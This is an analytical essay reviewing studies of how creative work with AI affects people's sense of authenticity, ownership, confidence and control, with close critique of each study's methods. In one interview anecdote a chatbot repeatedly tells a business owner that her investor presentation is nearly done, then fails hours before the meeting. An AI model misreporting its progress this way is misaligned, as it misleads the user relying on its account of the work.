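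Experienced writers may also keep most of what the AI gives them. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) reports on 36 marketing texts, nearly all by people with some experience writing for campaigns. On a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between the AI drafts and the participants' final versions was 0.84. But some participants had first exchanged as many as 18 messages with the chatbot, adjusting the tone or combining parts of several drafts. A final text close to the AI's last draft may therefore contain many of the writer's decisions.

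### What a log leaves out

Writers can take ideas from AI without copying any of its text. One student in the NIRVANA data gave ChatGPT the essay question, took ideas from its answer and then wrote the essay independently. Another asked for a full essay and used it only as a reference. Both count as lead authors, as do students who never opened ChatGPT.

A third student pasted in ChatGPT's draft, made small changes to suit their own style, and kept the position ChatGPT had chosen from the three in the assignment. This student counts as a collaborator under the ratios, although ChatGPT did most of the writing and made the main decision. Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that the student may have agreed with that position. Nobody asked what the student thought before ChatGPT answered, so we can't tell from the log whether the answer changed their mind.

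Two writers can also feel differently about the same amount of copying, since some care most about their ideas and others about their wording. One professional writer interviewed for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* couldn't claim any ownership of a text so unlike their own style. An amateur might keep just as much of an AI draft and feel that it was hers because the ideas were hers, yet a log would record the same reliance for both.

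Asking writers to explain their own logs would help. At the end of their study, Park and colleagues showed each participant a timeline of her exchanges with the AI and had her explain every rating. They used the explanations to check for careless answers but didn't analyse the reasons people gave. Those reasons might show whether a writer who asked for a third edit had stopped trusting her own sentences or just wanted to finish.

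## Surveys and interviews with people who use AI

Experiments and logs mostly capture tasks that a researcher set, such as a timed essay or a headline for earphones. Researchers usually have to ask people about the songs, stories and designs they make for their own reasons. One questionnaire can cover a year of someone's work instead of half an hour. But nobody randomly assigned who used AI or what they used it for, so heavy users may differ from light users in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

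### One work made alone and one made with AI

For *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg asked 651 adults who used AI at least twice a week to recall two creative works, one made alone and one made with AI. Participants described each work and rated how authentic they had felt while making it, meaning how much they had felt like themselves. They also answered questions about their motives, emotions and the work itself. The researchers ran the study three times, first with 201 people in the US, then with 250 in the UK, and then with 200 in the US. Writing and visual art were the most common kinds of work.

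| Average rating (1 to 7) | First US study, alone | First US study, with AI | UK study, alone | UK study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Creativity of the work | 5.40 | 4.48 | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 | 4.08 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Guilt | 1.48 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.84 |

The drop in authenticity is large, and it appeared again in the second US study, where the average fell from 6.15 to 5.30. People also felt guiltier about the work they had made with AI, but average guilt stayed near the bottom of the scale, so few can have felt very guilty.

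Carson and colleagues didn't measure self-efficacy or sense of agency. They came closest when they asked how creative the work was, but a designer can think a logo she made with AI is dull and still be as confident as ever that she could design a good one.

Each person rated both works, so the gap can't have arisen because AI users are gloomier or less confident than other people. But participants chose which works to recall, so the two works may have differed in more than the use of AI. Someone might recall a quilt she sewed for her sister's baby and a flyer she made with AI for an office party. She would have felt more like herself making the quilt even if she had designed the flyer by hand. In the UK study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they had made alone, but only 25 chose one as the work they had made with AI.

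Carson and colleagues checked what kinds of work people recalled and whether anyone had paid for it. Apart from the craft projects, the two sets looked similar, so the researchers concluded that the type of work didn't explain the results. The categories are very broad, though, and a love poem and a product description both count as writing. Asking people for two works with the same purpose, such as two birthday poems, would have been a stricter check.

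The researchers decided against assigning people to work with or without AI because they doubted that anyone would feel much love or authenticity in a task they had set. That concern seems fair, since in the Munich experiment the choice of topic made little difference to how meaningful people found the writing.

The order of the questions also affected some answers. UK participants who described their unaided work first reported a larger drop in positive feelings when they came to the AI work. They may have rated the AI work partly by comparison with the unaided work they had just remembered fondly.

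### How much did the amount of AI matter?

Carson and colleagues asked the UK participants how central AI had been to the work, from 1 (little or no role) to 7 (almost everything). Participants who rated AI as more central tended to feel slightly less authentic. The correlation was −0.13, so the two ratings shared less than 2% of their variation. Carson and colleagues conclude that the amount of AI use matters a little, but that any use seems to reduce how authentic people feel.

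If we assume that the average rating of AI's role was 4 and that ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, the correlation would predict an authenticity score of roughly 5.3 for works in which AI played little or no role. Works that people made alone averaged 6.21, so most of the gap would remain even when AI had done almost nothing.

When asked for something they had made with AI, people may have thought of work that mattered less to them. I find this more plausible than the idea that a single suggestion from a chatbot makes a poem feel spoiled, though some people may feel that way. A single rough rating of AI's role would also weaken the correlation, so the true link with authenticity could be somewhat stronger.

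### Was it the effort or the love?

People put much less effort into the works they made with AI (3.86 against 5.39 in the UK study). When Carson and colleagues controlled for effort, in effect comparing works that people found equally effortful, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared but the gap in authenticity remained.

The lower motivation has two possible explanations. AI may have taken over the demanding parts of the work, leaving people with less to get absorbed in. In that case, AI reduced their effort, which in turn lowered their motivation. Or people may have cared little about the work from the start, and so both used AI and put in little effort.

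In this second explanation, lack of interest is a confounder, meaning that it influences both AI use and the outcome and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Someone who finds writing her company newsletter tedious will probably hand it to a chatbot and report low motivation, but she would have reported low motivation without the chatbot too. Under both explanations, the gap should shrink once researchers control for effort, so they can't tell from its disappearance which is right.

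Carson and colleagues favor love as the explanation for the authenticity gap. They borrowed the idea from research on handmade goods, which buyers seem to like partly because they believe the goods contain the maker's love. Participants' ratings of statements such as "It contains love" averaged 5.60 for works they made alone and 3.92 for works they made with AI. In a mediation analysis, love accounted for 55% of the gap when it was the only explanation in the model, and 41% when the model also included effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness.

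In the second US study, researchers tried to change how much love people felt for their unaided work. Half of the participants read that they had probably felt passion while making it, then wrote about the parts they were passionate about. The other half read that creative work can feel routine, then wrote about the parts that did not excite them. Love averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, and authenticity averaged 6.19 and 6.10. Neither difference was statistically significant.

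This failure leaves the explanation untested rather than refuted. By Carson and colleagues' estimates, a difference of 0.33 points in love should change authenticity by only 0.13 to 0.17 points, which a study of 200 people would usually fail to detect. Participants' ratings of their unaided work were also close to the top of the scale. Trying to increase people's love for the work they made with AI would have left more room for a change and come closer to the question makers care about.

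### Creative with AI and creative in general

A survey by Faiella, Zielińska and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Still Creative?*, deals more directly with confidence. In December 2023, 273 English-speaking adults who had used an AI tool completed the Short Scale of Creative Self and a version about AI, in which "I trust my creative abilities" became "I trust my AI-augmented creative abilities". On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 3.90 on the general items and 3.22 on the AI items, a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations.

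Dolan's (2025) article on the survey, *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?*, answered yes in its headline. But Faiella and colleagues compared two beliefs that people held on the same day, which can't show that either belief had changed. People may feel less creative when they use AI even if it hasn't harmed their sense of their own creativity.

Some of the AI items are also oddly worded. "Creativity is an important part of myself" became "Creativity is an important part of my cyberhuman-self", and a person could easily disagree with that because she doesn't think of herself as a cyberhuman. The scale also covers creative identity, so the gap doesn't reflect confidence alone.

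Most participants in the study by Faiella and colleagues had hardly ever made anything creative with AI, so many were guessing how creative they would feel. They were asked how often they had done various creative activities with AI in the past year, on a scale where 1 means never. The average was roughly 1.3 (after undoing a square-root adjustment).

Their guesses depended partly on what they thought of the tools. Scores on the AI items correlated at 0.59 with trust in AI, but only at 0.39 with general creative beliefs. In 2023, it was reasonable to doubt that a chatbot would help much with a short story. Today's tools are far better, so the same survey might now find a smaller gap, or even one in the other direction.

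Faiella and colleagues also looked for people who felt uncreative in general but creative with AI. They found hardly any, and concluded that general creative confidence is necessary but not sufficient for feeling creative with AI. If so, AI can't do much to help beginners who doubt their creativity feel creative.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contained few people who felt uncreative. If scores followed a bell curve, only five or six of the 273 participants would have scored below 2.5 on the general items. With a correlation of 0.39, we would expect fewer than one of them to score above 4 on the AI items, even if general confidence weren't necessary for a high AI score. To test the claim, researchers would need to recruit many more people who doubt their creativity and give them time to make things with AI.

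### Two ways to misread a correlation

People who did more creative things with AI had slightly more general confidence in their creativity, with a correlation of 0.26. An optimistic reading is that making things with AI builds confidence.

But some people simply make a lot of things. In Faiella and colleagues' data, people who were more creatively active with AI were also more active without it (a correlation of 0.36), and people who were more active without it were more confident (0.40). Being an active maker could therefore produce at least part of the link between AI use and confidence. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be among people who were equally active without AI:

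(0.26 − 0.40 × 0.36) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.36²)) ≈ 0.14

About half of the correlation disappears. The remaining correlation has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.25, and other differences between people, such as how much free time they have, might explain it.

The survey also found that people who felt more creative with AI had fewer creative achievements, once Faiella and colleagues controlled for general creative beliefs and creative activity with AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that these people leave the creating to AI and achieve less as a result. Causation could also run the other way, if people with fewer achievements come to feel more creative with AI.

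The achievement questions weren't limited to the past year, however. They included whether people had ever sold any of their work, and ChatGPT had been available for only about a year, so most of these achievements probably came before it. It seems more likely that people who had already sold songs or paintings were less impressed by what AI could add.

### A large survey that its journal retracted

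The largest survey on reliance and confidence can't count as evidence for either side. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo on AI reliance and confidence among 1,923 adults in the US and Canada who had reportedly done work-like tasks with AI. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, promoted the paper in a press release, and *Time* and *Futurism* covered it. The journal retracted it in September because Baldeo had refused to share the data with its editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

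Other researchers had raised doubts within weeks of publication. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in a chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues then found discrepancies in the statistics, and she wrote that the results "appear to be mathematically impossible". They also wondered how Baldeo had recruited around 600 senior leaders and executives online, since such people rarely take part in surveys. One reference was to a paper that doesn't exist.

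Baldeo blamed the chart on a rendering error, supplied another reference and gave the journal proof of ethics approval. In July, before the retraction, she announced an expanded version of the paper in a press release, ID Quotient's *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026). According to the release, the data are private because the participants' consent and Canadian ethics rules restrict the sharing of individual records of how people used AI. That is a sensible concern for transcripts of people's work, but a much weaker reason to withhold the numerical ratings needed to check the averages.

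Baldeo also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the founder and chief executive of ID Quotient Advisory Group, which sells AI consulting, custom tools and workshops. In the press release, she said that the people who benefit most use AI to challenge and refine their own reasoning instead of delegating judgement to it. This may well be true, and several experiments found something similar about collaborative use. But the similarity shouldn't make the survey more credible, because anyone who had read those experiments could have predicted the same result without collecting data.

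Lee, Rintel and colleagues (2025), several of them at Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. People's confidence in their own ability to do a task and their confidence in AI both predicted whether they thought critically about the task and how much effort that took. The researchers treated confidence as a possible cause of how people use AI, so the results don't show whether using AI changed anyone's confidence. Microsoft sells AI tools, so it has an interest in how such surveys turn out.

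### Daily users who feel more capable

The most favourable evidence comes from long interviews. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day or were close to someone who did. The daily users recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices. A friend or relative joined some of the interviews, so the researchers could notice where that person saw things differently.

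Participants most often mentioned that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues call this an increase in agency, but they distinguish it from the sense of agency. Participants described something closer to self-efficacy. Lotte, a German flight attendant in her forties, said AI had helped her overcome a gap in her skills so that she could make music and become a DJ. Bandura's theory allows for this kind of benefit.

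Sheilagh, an American musician early in her career, valued the encouragement she got from AI. "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth," she said. Bandura thought encouragement alone was a weak source of confidence, but it may be enough to get someone to finish a song she would otherwise have abandoned, which would give her a success of her own.

Many of the same people worried about losing skills. Travis, an American who was relieved to have AI's help with data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself to work it out in his head. "You're getting dumb," he thought. Valerie, who used the time AI saved her at work to take longer lunches with colleagues, said she wanted to improve herself and "not become too reliant".

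These feelings are compatible because the gains were mostly in what people could do with AI, while the fears were about their abilities without it.

Beacock and colleagues' interviews can't show how common such gains are, because the main participants had to be daily users. Someone who tried writing songs with AI, felt useless and stopped would not have qualified. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot, and half come to feel more capable and half less. If all 50 who feel more capable keep using it but 40 of the others stop, an interviewer who talks to the 60 remaining users will find that 83% of them feel more capable.

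People also can't know how their lives would have gone without AI. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her faster career growth and higher pay. She may be right, since she used it to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and she said male colleagues had started to take her more seriously. But people often get better at their jobs and earn more as they gain experience.

How capable people felt didn't depend much on how well the AI had performed. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it reported several times that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and said that AI had taken her from fulfilling "60 percent" of her potential to more than 80. This general feeling is a poor guide to whether she could make another presentation alone, although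 she had just made one.

Most of the researchers worked at Google, which sells a chatbot, or at Gemic, a research firm, and Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the study. The published account still includes plenty of unflattering material, and Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory. The study covers daily life in general, so only a few of its cases involve anything like creative work.

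### Songs that need some work

*Beyond prompt engineering* (Tong, 2026) reports favourable findings about creative work from a survey of 355 non-music undergraduates taking an elective course in composition. More than three quarters had never composed anything before. They used text-to-music software, which generates music from a written description, and the course required them to keep refining what it produced.

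Students who felt better supported by the AI reported more ownership of their music. Tong proposes that support from AI makes students more confident that they can create something, which helps them become absorbed in the task. They then put more work into refining the piece, which makes it feel like theirs. The students' ratings were consistent with this explanation. Tong therefore suggests that AI can lead to the IKEA effect, in which people value something more because they helped make it, provided that they still do some of the work themselves.

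Without AI, these students might realistically have made no song at all. Comparisons with the trained musicians in He's experiment, whose sense of ownership fell as the software took over more of the work, should take this into account. A beginner may feel less ownership of her song than a composer would, but still more than she had before making it.

The survey can't show that refining the music caused the sense of ownership, though. The course required everyone to refine their pieces, so Tong had no comparison group of students who kept the first result. A student who enjoys the course will probably say that the software helped, that she felt confident and absorbed, that she worked hard and that the song is hers, so enjoyment could explain every link in the sequence. The sense of ownership might also have led students to put in more work, because people are more willing to refine a song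 that already feels like their own.

Tong may also overstate the effect of effort on ownership. Tong left out control, one of the three usual routes to ownership, reasoning that the software does most of the generating. But a student who spends an hour refining a song also makes many decisions about it. If those decisions make the song feel like hers, a model that measures only her engagement will attribute their effect to effort.

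The same ambiguity appears in interviews with musicians who used Rhapsody Refiner, an AI tool for making variations on music. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) reports that they often felt the finished songs were theirs and stressed the effort they had put in. But one musician liked "that it doesn't totally take charge", which concerns control rather than effort. The paper recommends that tools for people who value ownership should require effort from them. If the sense of ownership comes from control instead, a tool that chose the melody and made musicians work hard on details would do little to strengthen it.

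### Which comes first, low confidence or heavy use?

Suppose a survey finds that writers who use AI heavily have less confidence in their own writing. The AI may have weakened their confidence, or they may have turned to it because they already doubted themselves, as the less confident students in Jelson and colleagues' essay study seem to have done.

Lila, one of the Americans Beacock and colleagues interviewed, kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails and then blamed herself for wasting time. She had come to believe that anything it wrote would be better than what she could write, but she said this was "what I've been thinking my whole life". Much of her doubt was there before she used ChatGPT, though using it may also have made her less confident, since she said it reminded her of her shortcomings. On a questionnaire, she would simply look like someone whose confidence AI had damaged.

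Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead when they chose for themselves whether to use it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports two experiments in which people wrote plans for events, a task with no single right answer. In the first, 200 people could choose whether to ask an AI for advice. Those who asked had started with less confidence in themselves and more confidence in the AI. Afterwards, only the people who had declined advice had become more confident in themselves.

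The people who declined advice in the first experiment may have gained confidence for a reason other than working without AI, perhaps because they were better at planning events. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI.

The second experiment's questions were about the plan people had just made, so it doesn't show that they would be more confident planning the next event alone. The event planners could ignore the advice, so their results don't contradict the experiment described by Penn State, in which people who had to paste AI text were less confident afterwards. Low confidence can therefore lead people to use AI, which can then raise or lower their confidence, depending on how they use it and which kind of confidence the researcher asks about.

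Surveys that question the same people more than once can help to separate these effects. A common method uses two equations:

Later confidence = *a* + *b* × earlier confidence + *c* × earlier reliance

Later reliance = *d* + *e* × earlier reliance + *f* × earlier confidence

If *c* is negative, people who relied more on AI at the start ended up less confident than others who had started out equally confident. If *f* is negative, people who were less confident at the start later relied on AI more than others who had started out relying on it equally. If both are negative, the data fit the cycle of doubt and reliance that Krajcer and colleagues proposed.

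Wen and colleagues surveyed employees over a year, which is long enough to look for such patterns. But low confidence can itself raise people's scores on the dependence scale, so researchers could find that dependence predicts low confidence a year later mainly because the two measures overlap. Counting how often people use AI, and for which decisions, would avoid this problem.

Lasting differences between people are harder to deal with. A novelist who has always been anxious about her work might use AI more than her friends and also lose confidence faster than they do, but she would have done so without AI too. Controlling for her initial confidence doesn't fully remove this problem, because a single rating is a rough measure of how anxious she generally is. It is better to compare the novelist with herself, checking whether she is less sure than usual of her writing in the months after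 she has used AI more than usual. This takes at least three rounds of questions, and preferably many more, because a survey held every January would miss a loss of confidence that starts in March and ends in May.

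## Tools designed to leave decisions with the maker

Writers can keep decisions for themselves by not asking a chatbot for whole drafts, but many people don't hold back, as Jo and Raghavan's story experiment showed. Some designers have therefore tried to build that restraint into the software. Their tools may require people to make choices before the AI generates anything, or to provide more input. Others comment on a text instead of rewriting it, or show which words came from the AI.

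In all the main trials of these tools, participants rated the work they had just done, but nobody asked them how well they thought they could do the next piece without AI. The trials can therefore show only whether a tool changed what people did and how they felt about it, not whether it changed their confidence in working unaided.

### Settling choices before anything appears

Someone who types "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends" into an ordinary image generator gets a finished picture, perhaps a watercolour of a party on a patio at dusk, although she mentioned none of these details. She can ask for changes, but Wang and Pushkarna argue that the polished picture has by then become an anchor, so she edits the AI's idea instead of developing her own. Their tool, Google DeepMind's Proactive Co-Creator (2026), presents these choices earlier in the process.

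If she types the same prompt there, she first sees three questions about details she left open, such as the setting or the mood. Each has three to five possible answers, plus a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI.

Next, she can inspect a diagram of the scene. The cat and the bunnies have solid borders because she named them, while the patio has a dashed border because the AI added it. Labelled lines show relationships, such as "hosting". She can delete the patio, change the cat's breed or add a guest. Another control sets how much the AI adds. On low, it keeps to what she typed. On medium, it might add a party table, and on high, a disco ball.

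She then adjusts the lighting, camera angle and art style in a separate panel. The software combines her choices into a longer prompt and displays it beside the original for her to check. She generates the picture only after that, and can also use it as the starting point for a video.

The eight colleagues in Wang and Pushkarna's trial used the tool for 30 minutes, making whatever they liked. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, agency averaged 4.09, control 3.89, ownership 3.22 and authorship 2.75. The trial had no comparison group. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.8 for agency and from about 2.0 to 4.5 for ownership, so the tool may have raised ownership, lowered it or left it unchanged.

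Few participants gave ownership ratings close to the average, also. Half gave ratings of 4 or more, so the other half must have averaged about 2. One participant who felt no ownership of the final product explained that he had been choosing among options "at every step of the way", and by the end he didn't know "if this was what I wanted in the first place".

One participant made more explicit choices than he would have with an ordinary generator, but the AI had written the options. If the tool offers a birthday, a tea party and a disco, a user who picks the tea party has made a decision, but she may never think of an event that wasn't listed. The tool may therefore anchor users to its list of options instead of to a generated picture. Another participant, who had started without a clear idea, said "I might have felt more ownership if I had the idea fully myself". This fits the earlier finding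 that people feel more ownership when they think alone before using AI, and suggests settling on an idea before opening the tool.

*GhostWriter* (2024) describes a writing tool that gives people control over the AI's style. The paper concludes that agency over the process influences people's sense of ownership but isn't enough to produce it. One participant said the only way to feel ownership "is if I weren't using the tool".

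The questions were still the most successful part of Wang and Pushkarna's design. All eight participants said they had more agency with them than with their usual tools, and one designer said the questions exposed things he hadn't thought through. Opinions of the diagram were more mixed. Participants compared the tools from memory, and Wang and Pushkarna didn't measure how good the results were, how well they matched what people had wanted, or how much time the extra steps added.

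### Comments instead of rewrites

When the writer with the railway station asks a chatbot to fix her paragraph, she gets a new paragraph. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that would instead put comments in the margin of her Microsoft Word document, each attached to the words it concerns. A comment beside "dark, gloomy platform" might point out that one adjective would do, but she would still have to decide which one to cut.

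The software places each comment by having GPT-4o quote the exact words it refers to. It discards any comment whose quoted words aren't in the document. If the words occur more than once, the software uses the surrounding sentence or paragraph to find the right place.

Lou and colleagues compared these comments with an ordinary chat window in the same program. Each of 22 students used both in revising four essays, all written by other people and taken from practice materials for a US college entrance exam. They had eight minutes per essay. In two essays they worked on grammar and wording, and in the other two on argument and structure.

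| Average | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, wording task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 186 | 69 |
| "I am the main contributor" to the revision | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| In control of the revision | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| My name should appear as reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 52 | 81 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 41 | 73 |

The tool changed both what people did and how they felt, but the two versions gave different kinds of help. Chat replies averaged 302 words and could contain a complete revised essay, which one student "kind of just copy-pasted". The comments averaged 29 words. A chatbot told to give only short pieces of advice might therefore work just as well, wherever the advice appears on the screen, and it would be much easier to build.

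The students had to work much harder with comments. Several welcomed this because it made them think, although people who sign up for a study may be more patient than someone with a deadline in an hour. The students took about as long with either version, but the eight-minute limit left little room for a difference.

Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were comparable in quality, but they report no quality ratings. On the wording task, students changed only 7% of the essay with comments, compared with 22% with chat. Without quality ratings, we can't tell whether the students using comments avoided needless changes or left mistakes uncorrected. The students were also revising strangers' essays, so the students' own ratings concern their contribution to the revision, not how attached a writer would feel to her own story after using the comments.

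### Making people put more in

A designer can also require more from the maker before the AI writes anything. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. Each person wrote one story alone and produced three with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts of different lengths.

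| What the person wrote | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental demand (1 to 7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 1.61 | 5.3 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.9 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 8.4 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 4.10 | 9.5 |

(The three-word prompts probably didn't take most people five minutes. The times varied so much that a few very slow participants must have raised the average.)

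Longer prompts clearly increased people's sense of ownership, but the longest ones seem hardly worth the effort. People wrote about as many words as the finished story contained, found this about as demanding as writing alone, and saved about a minute, yet felt 1.7 points less ownership than with writing alone. Prompts of 50 to 100 words took less than half as long as writing alone and restored almost half of the ownership lost with a three-word prompt.

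In a second experiment with 34 new people, even longer prompts didn't increase people's sense of ownership, which averaged 4.69 for prompts of at least 150 words and 4.54 for prompts of at least 200.

Few people would accept a compulsory word count, so Joshi and Vogel also tested a button that people had to hold down to submit a short prompt. The wait was up to a minute for a very short prompt and disappeared at 150 words. Among 156 people, those with a delay wrote about 75 words on average, compared with 35 for those with an ordinary button, although some people held the button down instead of writing more.

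Joshi and Vogel's later paper, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested whether such a delay also affects ownership, this time with GPT-4.5 and 29 people. It also tested a slider that people had to move up and down to submit a short prompt, with 203 movements required for a 15-word prompt. Median ownership was 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so growing used to the task may explain part of the increase. The delay and the slider also made people more frustrated, though typical frustration remained low.

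Ownership correlated more strongly with how much people had to think (0.50) than with how many words they wrote (0.28). A second experiment gives some further reason to doubt that length drives ownership. Whenever people stopped typing, the AI displayed a question to help them add detail, for example about how the characters' relationship affects the story. With the delay or the slider, typical prompts grew to about 150 words, but ownership was not reliably higher than without the questions. Each side of the comparison had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

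None of these experiments had judges rate the stories, so a designer who wants to increase ownership this way knows roughly how much time and irritation it adds, but not whether readers would like the stories more or less.

### Showing which words came from the AI

Some tools let people ask the AI for anything but keep its contribution visible. Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, tested a writing program that highlights in orange any text the writer pastes from GPT-4. Writers can also mark their own sentences in green if the AI influenced them. A pie chart shows the share of each kind of text, and a timeline shows every request. Writers can click a highlighted passage to see which request produced it.

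Thirteen published creative writers spent 20 minutes writing a story with this program and 20 minutes writing another with a plain chat interface. AI text made up 3.5% of the stories written with the program and 13.7% of those written with the chat interface. The writers sent about the same number of requests in both cases, so they seem to have consulted the AI just as often but kept less of its wording when they used the program.

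It is less clear that the writers made more of the decisions. The orange highlight disappears from any words the writer changes, and one participant said the display encouraged them "to modify text generated by the machine". For example, if GPT-4 suggests that the porter on the platform died years ago and the writer puts this in her own words, the pie chart counts the sentence as hers unless she marks it green. The writers marked only 3% of their text that way. The display may have led some of them to develop their own ideas and others to paraphrase GPT-4's.

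Participants had also read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing before the session. This may have made them keener than usual to keep the orange share down once they could see it.

In interviews, the writers said they felt more aware and more in control. One had worried about overusing the AI and was pleased to see that 90 or 95% of the text was human-written. If people tend to overestimate how much they have borrowed, a display like this could correct that. But two participants worried that it could make writers self-conscious about how others would see their use of AI. The sessions had a fixed length and nobody judged the stories, so the trial did not measure whether the display slowed writers down or made their stories worse.

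*Who Owns the Text?*, an experiment with 176 people, used an editor that showed GPT-4o's suggestions only when the writer asked for one. Each suggestion was at most a sentence long and appeared in grey, then turned black once the writer accepted it. People still felt less ownership of the texts they wrote with AI than of the one they wrote alone. Some of that gap may come from the type of writing, because the unaided text was always an email and the others were a project proposal and a cover letter. The suggestions were grey for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether ownership would have fallen further if they hadn't been.

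### Feeling in control and being in control

These tools could make people feel more in control without giving them more control. The clearest evidence comes from *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, in which 18 people, half of them professional creative writers, each spent 15 minutes with one of three writing programs. In all three, GPT-3.5 continued the person's text with up to about 100 words. One looked like a chat with a robot called Wordsworth, another had a sparkling quill button, and the third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity.

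The menus and sliders did nothing, but five of the six people who used them saw them as important points of control, and one said that "the more control the user has, then the more confident the user feels". The sixth turned down the verbosity and creativity settings halfway through and noticed that the text didn't change much.

The program's appearance also seems to have affected how people thought about the division of work. Those who used Wordsworth talked more about who had contributed the ideas, even though it could only continue the text and give scripted replies. With six people per program, the interviews can't establish how common these reactions are, but they show that a person can think she has control that she doesn't.

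The title comes from a novelist who compared the experience to 1950s pancake mix. As he told it, people felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the manufacturers told them to add an egg that the mix didn't need. The slider that people pumped to submit a short prompt is a fairly clear example of an unnecessary egg. It had no influence on the story, but one participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" because they had worked for it.

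Matching the AI's style to the writer's can have a similar effect. In *Who Owns the Text?*, half of the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated features such as its tone and sentence structure. They reported 0.43 points more ownership than the other half, even though the AI's share of their text was five percentage points higher. This may be acceptable for a cover letter, but it could make over-reliance harder to notice for a novelist who wants to know which sentences she wrote.

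The best reply to the objection is that some tools also changed the work, so people's stronger sense of control or ownership had some basis in fact. In Lou and colleagues' study, students pasted far less text when they had comments, and they had to judge each suggestion separately. Longer prompts also gave people real influence over the story. The similarity in meaning between prompt and story rose from 0.27 for three-word prompts to 0.59 for prompts of at least 150 words, on a scale where 1 means identical.

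Unlike the dummy sliders, the Proactive Co-Creator's diagram and settings do affect the prompt, but Wang and Pushkarna didn't check whether people ended up closer to the picture they wanted. They could ask users to describe that picture in advance, then give half of them a version whose diagram has no effect. If both groups reported the same sense of agency, the high ratings would be poor evidence of control.

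People can also underestimate their own influence. The participant who chose at every step felt no ownership, but his choices had influenced the result, even if he had not thought of the options. Some writers found ways to control their work that the designers had not built in. One writer who used Wordsworth felt in charge because "I kept the parts I liked, I deleted the parts I didn't like".

How much an illusion of control matters depends on what the maker wants. Someone making a cat picture for a friend's birthday may lose nothing if a slider makes the process more enjoyable without giving them real control. A novelist who wants to choose how her book ends loses something if the settings only make her feel that she chose, and she is less likely to go back and change the ending.
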